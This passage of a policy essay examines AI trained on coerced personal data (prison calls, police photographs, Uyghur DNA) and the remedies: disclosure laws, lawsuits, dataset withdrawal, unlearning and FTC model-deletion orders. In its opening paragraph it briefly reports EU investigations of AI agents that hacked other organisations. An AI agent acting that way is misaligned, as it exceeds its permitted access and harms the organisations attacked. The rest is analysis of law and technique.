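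Enforcement began soon afterwards, when the AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright law, including companies that had not published a summary. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for not answering. By December the Commission was also preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, but Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) explains that these concern AI agents that hacked other organisations.

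The AI Office has also launched a tool for whistleblowers. It may be more useful than the summaries for identifying coerced data, since insiders exposed the Israeli army's model and the summaries depend on developers reporting on themselves.

By early December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one. In August AIAL had found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax, but by December DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent had also published summaries. Pressure from the AI Office may explain part of the increase. Smaller developers and public projects, such as Pleias in France and the Swiss AI Initiative, got the best grades, while OpenAI's summaries got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Several of IBM's models were listed without a summary, even though IBM had earned full marks for disclosing its data in the voluntary Transparency Index.

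### California's law and the trade-secret defence

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI that is publicly available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) notes that the summary must address twelve topics. These include the datasets' sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they contain personal information, and when the data was collected, but they do not include consent.

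Disclosing sources or owners could reveal more than the EU form does. A developer that bought recordings from a prison telephone company might have to name the seller, even if the deal was private. But it might instead write "licensed speech data from commercial partners" and argue that a high-level description is enough.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to block California's training data law. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and said its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* describes the company's claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution, which protect free speech, property and due process.

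On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend California's AB 2013, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The judge did not decide whether the law is constitutional, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator*. xAI appealed. In July, California's attorney general told the appeals court that the law regulates only commercial speech because it requires facts that help consumers choose between products, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). CAIDP, which supports the law, expected a decision by the end of 2026, according to its *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*.

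Trade secrecy is a reasonable defence for details that a competitor could copy, such as a developer's exact mixture of data or its method of filtering web pages. The defence is weaker for the fact that a model was trained on prisoners' calls. A rival might learn that such calls are useful, but it would still need a prison contractor willing to sell them. Much of the value of keeping that fact secret would come from avoiding public anger, which trade-secret law does not exist to prevent. CAIDP also objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data as its own secret, an objection that would be even stronger for data taken by force.

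### What lawsuits can bring out

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial. This process, called discovery, has revealed facts about training data that companies had not volunteered. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by book authors, the court found in June 2025 that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, court filings disclosed Meta employees' internal messages about downloading books from a pirate library. AIAL, by contrast, found that none of the summaries it assessed mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits.

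Discovery could reveal just as much about coerced data. The people who sued Securus over recorded calls with lawyers could in principle have asked which of the recordings it had used to train software. But courts often keep such documents confidential, and a settlement can end discovery early. Someone in Xinjiang cannot safely sue anyone, and an army can usually rely on state immunity or official secrecy.

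Claimants may also need evidence of training before a court will consider their case. In November 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) advised the EU's Court of Justice on a Hungarian publisher's claim against Google. It concluded that the questions about training were hypothetical, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. The opinion does not bind the court, but if the court agrees, a family that only suspects a developer of using a son's police photograph could face the same obstacle.

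The TRAIN Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2024 and again in 2025, would let copyright owners subpoena a developer's training records if they believe in good faith that it used their work. If the developer refused, courts would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise. The bill would help novelists much more than prisoners, because US copyright generally protects spoken words only if the speaker records them or authorises the recording. A person whose telephone was tapped therefore probably owns no copyright in the call.

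Another 2025 bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would let people sue companies that train on their personal data without express prior consent. This bill comes closer to addressing the wrong done to a prisoner, and a lawsuit under it would also open the company's records to discovery. European lawmakers have also focused on copyright. In March 2026 the European Parliament urged new rules to protect creative works from AI training, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026).

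### Systems outside the rules

The disclosure laws do not cover most of the known cases. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. California exempts systems built for those purposes if only federal agencies can use them. The Israeli army's Arabic model would fall outside both laws even without these exemptions, because the army has not offered it to the public or put it on the European market.

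The EU's requirement to publish a summary of training data also does not cover narrow models. A program that only recognises faces or transcribes speech is not a general-purpose model, however much data it was trained on. Securus's software, which flags calls for prison staff, is probably too narrow as well, and Securus sells it to American prisons and jails. California's law does not seem to cover it either, because the public cannot use it.

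The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, which include many uses of face recognition. Article 10 covers the origin of training data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. This information is more useful to an investigator than anything in the public template. The original purpose could expose the police dataset, because officers took those photographs for identity cards. But developers keep this information in technical files for regulators.

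Fine-tuning creates another gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model usually has to publish a summary only if it uses more than about a third of the computing power that trained the original. Fine-tuning a large downloaded model on 10,000 hours of tapped calls would take a tiny fraction of that. The original developer's summary would not mention the calls, and the company that added them would not have to publish one. Summaries also don't cover data that a developer uses only for testing, such as the mugshots in NIST's face recognition tests.

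### Presuming that data is coerced

All these laws leave outsiders to prove that data was coerced, whereas US import law puts the burden of proof on the company. Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, customs officials presume that goods involved forced labour if they were made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by companies on a government list. An importer can overcome the presumption only with "clear and convincing evidence". The rule applies even to a shirt sewn in Vietnam if the cotton came from Xinjiang.

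Lawmakers could write a similar rule for data, listing police forces, prisons and state laboratories in places with well-documented repression. Regulators would presume that face photographs, DNA and private conversations from those sources had been collected by coercion. A developer could not sell a model trained on them without showing that they had not been.

The best argument for such a rule is that ordinary evidence of consent is worthless where people cannot speak freely. Several auditing firms stopped inspecting factories in Xinjiang in 2020, partly because workers could not talk to them safely. A signed consent form from a police station is unreliable for the same reason. The developer is also better placed than the victims to investigate, because it can question its supplier and refuse to buy the data. Lord Bingham used similar reasoning when he proposed that tribunals rather than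 suspects should have to resolve doubts about torture.

The presumption would be harder to enforce for datasets than for clothing. Officials can stop a shirt at a port, and laboratories can sometimes test where its cotton grew. Datasets are downloaded across borders, and no test of a finished model can reliably show which region its data came from. Enforcement would therefore depend on paperwork, and a supplier could avoid the presumption by deleting the name of the police bureau. That would give dishonest suppliers an advantage over those who keep complete records.

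A presumption would also affect many suppliers whose data was not coerced. In the earlier example, a program that screened 10,000 datasets flagged 16 coerced ones and about 200 others. If every flag triggered a presumption, about 200 honest suppliers would have to prove their innocence so that regulators could stop 16 dishonest ones. Some could not afford to, and developers might respond by dropping whole languages. Speech software could then stop working for Uyghur exiles, whom the rule is meant to protect. Limiting the rule to police, prison and state sources would avoid much of this, because it would exclude recordings that exiles made themselves.

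The list would also depend on which government writes it. Import rules target foreign producers, and a US government that listed police laboratories in Xinjiang might not list prisons in Texas. A rule based on how much power the collector has over people, such as one covering all prisons, would be fairer than one based on geography. The EU's ban on forced-labour products, which applies from December 2027, does not presume that goods from particular regions were made with forced labour, so the authorities must prove their case.

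On balance, a narrow presumption seems worth having for DNA, face photographs and private conversations. It should apply when the data comes from a listed collector or when the seller will not identify the collector. Someone who compiles web text may not know where every page came from, but a company selling 10,000 hours of telephone calls should know who recorded them.

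## What happens to a model once such data is found in it

Once someone establishes that a developer trained a model on coerced data, a journal can retract the papers that describe the model, and the dataset's publisher can withdraw the dataset. The developer can try to remove the data's influence from the model, or a regulator can order the developer to destroy the model. Retraction and withdrawal are the weakest of these remedies because they leave the model unchanged.

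### Retracting the papers

In November 2025 the publisher Springer Nature began to retract 38 papers, conference proceedings and book chapters about software meant to recognise autistic children by their faces. The researchers had used versions of a dataset that Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer, made in 2019 and put on Kaggle, a Google site for sharing machine-learning data. According to The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications*, the dataset contained more than 2,900 photographs of children, half of them labelled autistic, and Piosenka had downloaded pictures from websites about autism.

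Springer Nature gave two grounds for the retractions. The labels were unreliable because nobody could confirm which children had autism, and the publisher concluded that there was no ethical approval or consent for the images. The evidence does not fully support its conclusion about consent. The autism researcher Gail Alvares told The Transmitter that the families probably had not agreed to research use. Tim Kersjes, a head of research integrity at Springer Nature, said there was no way of knowing, according to Medical Brief's *Why dozens of autism publications were retracted*. Piosenka had argued on Kaggle that the pictures were public and that helping to detect autism early was ethical. Nobody has a record of consent, which is roughly what journals also found about the DNA of Uyghurs and Tibetans. Although nobody forced these children to pose, a small child cannot refuse when an adult puts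 a photograph online.

Other publishers acted too. IEEE, a professional body for engineers, put expressions of concern on 25 articles. *PLOS One* retracted two articles in December 2025. According to the journal's retraction notice (2025), one research team replied that it had used the Kaggle data in good faith, following what it took to be standard practice in computer science. In March 2026 dozens of papers from other publishers still had no notice. *Brain Sciences* did not retract a 2022 study by Mujeeb Rahman and Subashini until October 2026.

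Journals retract a paper to warn later researchers not to build on it, but the trained network stays on the authors' computers. *PLOS One*'s retraction notices contain no request to delete a network. If the diagnoses had been accurate, the editors' only ground for retraction would have been missing consent.

### Withdrawing the dataset

Kaggle had removed Piosenka's dataset by May 2022 for violating its terms of service. Piosenka put the files on Google Drive, and other Kaggle users posted copies. The blog post *Burt! This bloke won't Kaggle!* (Smut Clyde, 2026) describes a copy that had grown to 3,374 images. Springer Nature found two copies on Kaggle in 2025, and they disappeared only after The Transmitter asked Google about them.

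In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan traced two much larger datasets that their creators had withdrawn in April 2019. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M held about ten million photographs of 100,000 people. DukeMTMC contained video of people walking around Duke University's campus. One of its creators later apologised for breaking the rules on research with human subjects.

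Peng and colleagues examined about a fifth of the papers that cited each dataset. In the sampled papers from 2020, the year after the withdrawals, researchers used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. That suggests totals of about 270 and 365 uses that year. Two public archives still offered the original MS-Celeb-1M, five derived datasets still contained its images, and 20 pages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, still offered models trained on it.

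Restrictions on use were also lost when the data was copied. Microsoft had allowed only non-commercial research, yet 18 of the 21 GitHub pages that Peng and colleagues found offered their models under commercial licences. One developer wrote in an online discussion that people assume data licences do not apply to models "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did".

Microsoft told a reporter that it had removed the dataset "because the research challenge is over", but it did not tell anyone to stop using the data. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) proposes that creators who withdraw a dataset file a standard report explaining why and what users should do next. This would help researchers who don't know about the withdrawal, but it wouldn't stop those who would ignore it.

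Researchers still use the withdrawn photographs. *MSConv* (2025) trains a face recogniser on MS1MV3, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M with 5.1 million photographs of 93,000 people, and calls that dataset widely used. Privacy researchers also use them. In *How Private is Private?* (2026), Wei, Yu and colleagues compare ways of disguising faces on a benchmark they built partly from another version of MS-Celeb-1M and from MegaFace, a dataset that the University of Washington stopped distributing in 2020.

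*Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) compared MS1MV3, a dataset derived from MS-Celeb-1M, with WebFace42M, another large training collection, and flagged 82,780 of the roughly 93,400 people in MS1MV3 as appearing in both. If the matches are right, destroying every copy of MS-Celeb-1M would still leave developers with pictures of nearly nine in ten of these people.

Whoever withdraws a dataset also cannot warn most of the people who trained on it. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the records of 1.9 million models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 7.1% listed a training dataset, and 29.6% listed the model they were built from.

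### Making the model forget

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been in its training set. The exact method is to retrain the model from scratch without that data. A developer can reduce the retraining by splitting the training set in advance into, say, 20 parts, training a separate model on each, and combining their predictions. If the tapped calls are all in one part, the developer has to retrain only one model, but if they are spread across every part, it has to retrain all 20. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (2025) notes that with large models, developers can often set up such schemes only for fine-tuning, not for the initial training.

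Even exact retraining has a loophole, because the developer could use the old model to transcribe recordings for the new training set. A regulator that orders retraining should therefore bar the developer from training on the old model's outputs as well as on the calls.

Approximate methods adjust the existing weights instead. One of the simplest reverses the usual training step on the unwanted records:

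new weight = old weight + (learning rate × slope)

Ordinary training subtracts the last term, which lowers the loss on a record. Adding it raises the loss, so the model gets worse at predicting the record. The developer usually keeps training on other data at the same time so that the model does not lose its other abilities.

The developer then checks whether the model still reproduces the records or answers questions about them. A model can pass these checks and still retain the information. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compared models that had been made to unlearn data with models retrained without it. Internally, the unlearned models differed from the retrained ones more than the retrained ones differed from each other. The unlearned models also recovered the removed information faster when trained on it again.

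Forgotten content can sometimes return without any further training. Developers often compress a finished model by rounding its weights so that it runs on cheaper computers, and the rounding can undo unlearning. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.27, and the compressed format can store only 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Both values round to 0.3, so the change is lost. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, tested seven unlearning methods on a language model with 8 billion weights. When they compressed the model to 4 bits per weight, content it had apparently forgotten returned, even where the model had passed an audit at full precision. No method combined thorough forgetting, good performance on everything else and resistance to compression. Milder compression does less damage, and results at 8 bits stay close to those at full precision, according to *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through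 the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026).

An auditor could test for traces of the data by briefly retraining the model on some of the forgotten calls, but any model would learn something from them. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) therefore counts recovery as evidence only if it is faster than in a comparison model that was never trained on the data and gets the same extra training. The developer hoped to avoid training such a model, and if it does train one, it might as well use that model instead of the original. For a very large model, an auditor would probably have to settle for testing the method on a smaller one.

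Unlearning is also poorly suited to coerced data because researchers mostly test it on particular facts and passages, such as copyrighted news articles, while a model trained on tapped calls may learn a whole dialect. If those calls were the only recordings of the dialect, a model retrained without them would transcribe it poorly, so complete unlearning would remove that skill too. If a developer removes the content of the calls but the model still transcribes the dialect just as well, the developer keeps the main benefit of recording them.

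### Ordering a company to destroy the model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete models. It first did so in 2019, after accusing the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica of collecting Facebook users' data by deception. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025) recounts that the order covered the data and "any algorithms or equations derived from" it. Cambridge Analytica was already bankrupt, so the order had little effect on it.

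In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition, used their photos to develop its own face recognition software, and kept the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos from deactivated accounts and the models it had developed from users' photos.

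Lee counts at least nine FTC settlements with such a clause after Cambridge Analytica. One of the broadest followed a 2023 complaint that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used another company's face recognition system unfairly. Rite Aid had to delete the data and any models derived from it "in whole or in part", and to ask third parties that had received the data to do the same. Third parties may not comply with such a request, and a model that one of them has already distilled or sold may remain in use after the original is deleted.

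### OkCupid and Clarifai

In September 2014 Matthew Zeiler, chief executive of the AI company Clarifai, emailed a founder of the dating site OkCupid. Zeiler wrote that OkCupid "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data", according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. The two companies did no business together, but OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai.

OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million users' photographs, along with demographic and location information. Its president and chief technology officer helped arrange the transfer, according to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*. Clarifai paid nothing and signed no formal agreement, and OkCupid set no limits on how it could use the pictures. In its privacy policy, OkCupid had promised to share personal information only with certain kinds of company, unless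 it first told users and let them opt out. Clarifai was not such a company, and OkCupid did not tell its users about the transfer.

The New York Times revealed the transfer in 2019. The complaint alleges that OkCupid and its owner, Match, prepared a misleading statement for the newspaper, and that OkCupid told users who asked that it had not released their information. In May 2022 the FTC had to petition to make Match hand over documents, according to Biometric Update's *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing*.

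The FTC announced a settlement on 30 March 2026, more than eleven years after the transfer. For 20 years, the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) bars OkCupid and Match Group Americas, which provides services to it, from misrepresenting how they handle personal data. They must also file a compliance report and keep records. They neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and they paid nothing. The Next Web explains that the FTC has no power to fine companies for a first violation of this type. The law firm Venable's commentary, *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026), notes that, unlike many earlier privacy orders, this one does not require the companies to have a compliance programme or notify people.

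The order does not require anyone to delete photographs or models, and Clarifai is not a party to it. But Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photographs. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had deleted any models trained on them and had not shared the data with third parties. These are the company's own statements. It did not disclose how long it had used the models, and The Next Web points out that nobody knows whether versions of the models survive elsewhere.

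OkCupid's users benefited more from Clarifai's decision to delete than from the law. The settlement and the attention from Congress may have influenced that decision, but another company in Clarifai's position could have kept everything.

### From deception to coercion

If destroying a model is a fair response to a broken privacy promise, it should be at least as fair when the people in the data could not refuse. But Cambridge Analytica, Everalbum and OkCupid all faced accusations of deception, and they are imperfect precedents for coerced data because a company can coerce people without deceiving them. For example, a prison telephone company may announce that it records calls and mention AI training in its terms, but its customers still have to accept because they have no other way to call home.

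The same American statute also bans unfair practices, broadly those that cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. A prisoner's call fits the condition about avoidance much better than a dating profile does. The company would argue that safer prisons outweigh the injury, and a court might require proof of harm beyond lost privacy. The FTC sought deletion on grounds of unfairness in the Rite Aid case, though its complaint concerned how Rite Aid used a system, not how anyone had obtained the training data.

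Consumer law cannot reach the worst collectors, since the FTC has no authority over a Chinese police bureau or the Israeli army. The FTC could act against an American company that trained on data they collected, but the people in that data are not its customers and may never have heard of the company.

### What European regulators can order

Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, unlawful training does not automatically make later use of a model unlawful, but regulators can still act on the training itself. They can fine the developer, temporarily restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If erasing only that part is impossible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both.

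Any such order has to be proportionate. Regulators may consider the risk to the people in the data, how serious the violation was, how much personal data it involved, whether the remedy is technically and financially feasible, and whether the developer could fix the problem by retraining. They can order erasure without a request from someone in the data, which matters for people who are in prison or would be in danger if they complained.

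The opinion offers less protection against a developer that profits from coerced data without retaining it. A regulator could penalise a company for training a dialect model on tapped calls, but the company could probably keep using the model if it showed that no caller could be identified from it.

European regulators would also struggle to apply these rules to the collectors. The EU's main data protection regulation does not cover national security, and separate rules govern police work. The regulation is more likely to apply to a company that buys police recordings and trains a commercial product on them.

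### Whether deletion is worth it

Lee argues that deletion is often the wrong remedy. When a regulator orders it because of how a company got its data, the order rests on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Lee compares this to the rule that keeps illegally obtained evidence out of court. But one company may collect the data, another may train the model, and hundreds more may build products on it. Deletion can then burden innocent customers while doing little to the wrongdoer.

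OkCupid broke its promise to its users, but the models belonged to Clarifai, so an order to delete them would not have directly cost OkCupid anything. Clarifai bore some responsibility because its chief executive had asked for the data, but its customers may not have known where the software came from. A regulator could protect those customers by giving them a few months to switch to a replacement, unless the model was being used to expose people or help arrest them.

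Deletion alone is also a weak deterrent. Suppose coerced recordings earn a company an extra $1 million a year for six years, with a one-in-four chance of being exposed at the end of the fourth year. If the company has a clean model ready to replace the old one, deletion costs it the last two years' gain, $2 million. The expected loss is $500,000 out of $6 million. A fine on top of deletion would have to reach $22 million before the recordings stopped being profitable on average.

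The calculation changes if the company has no replacement. A developer that might lose a model it spent $100 million on has a strong reason to question its suppliers, even if the suspicious recordings would add only $1 million to the model's value. Defenders of deletion can fairly say that the threat is meant to do this. But the threat is strong because most of what the developer would lose came from properly collected data, and carrying it out would be wasteful for the same reason.

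The waste is smaller than it seems when the developer can retrain. It still has its code and the rest of its data, so it loses only the cost of another training run and whatever the coerced data contributed. Lee makes the related point that a tainted model can be replaced rather than just removed. If a comparable model could easily have been trained on lawful data, an order to retrain on lawful data removes the taint and leaves customers with a product.

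It is hardest to judge whether destroying a model is proportionate when the coerced data is a tiny share of its training data. A thousand hours of tapped calls in a million hours of speech is only 0.1%, which counts against destroying the model, but those calls might be 90% of its training recordings in one dialect, and the developer might sell the model to police who use it on speakers of that dialect. Regulators should consider what the data added and what the model does, as well as the total volume. Securus's call-monitoring model is at one extreme. At the other is a model that gained almost nothing from the data and retains no one's details. In that case, it seems enough to fine the developer, delete the recordings and leave them out of the next version.

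Whether deleting a model helps the victims depends on how it affected them. If it could reproduce their photographs or was used to monitor their calls, deletion stops that, at least until someone trains another. OkCupid's users gained some assurance that Clarifai no longer has their pictures, but they received no money. The order also gives them no right to learn whether their pictures were among the three million.

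Deletion can also leave victims worse off by destroying evidence. Someone who wants to sue over a recorded call may need the training set to prove it included the call, and the model to show what it retained. Before deletion, a regulator should place the records and a copy of the model with a court or an independent custodian, sealed and unavailable for commercial use.

### Paying people or giving them control

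A regulator could compensate victims without destroying the model by ordering the developer to pay them what it gained from the coerced data. It could add a fine so that getting caught costs more than asking permission would have.

Clearview AI, which scraped faces from social networks to build a search tool for police, shows how compensation can go wrong. Its 2024 class-action settlement was to give the people in its database a 23% stake in the company, because Clearview could not afford a large cash payment. Those people would gain most if the company that took their faces did well. For prisoners or Palestinians, a share in the business that monitors them would be worse than no payment.

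Paying victims also presumes that they are willing to sell, but some would prefer that nobody used their recordings at any price. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* describes a collection of photographs that gives its subjects more control. They agreed to take part and can withdraw at any time, after which the dataset's makers remove the image and, if possible, replace it with a similar one. Withdrawal changes only the dataset, so models already trained on it would need separate rules.

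A regulator could first suspend the model, since a temporary restriction is among the EDPB's options. It could then ask the people in the data, or representatives they trust, whether they want the developer to destroy the model, pay them compensation, or hand the model over for a purpose they choose. Former prisoners might want Securus's model gone but accept a captioning tool for deaf prisoners built from the same calls. If the regulator cannot consult anyone safely and a government or company is using the model against the people whose data trained it, destroying the model is the better default, because those people can be compensated later but cannot get back the years they might spend under arrest.
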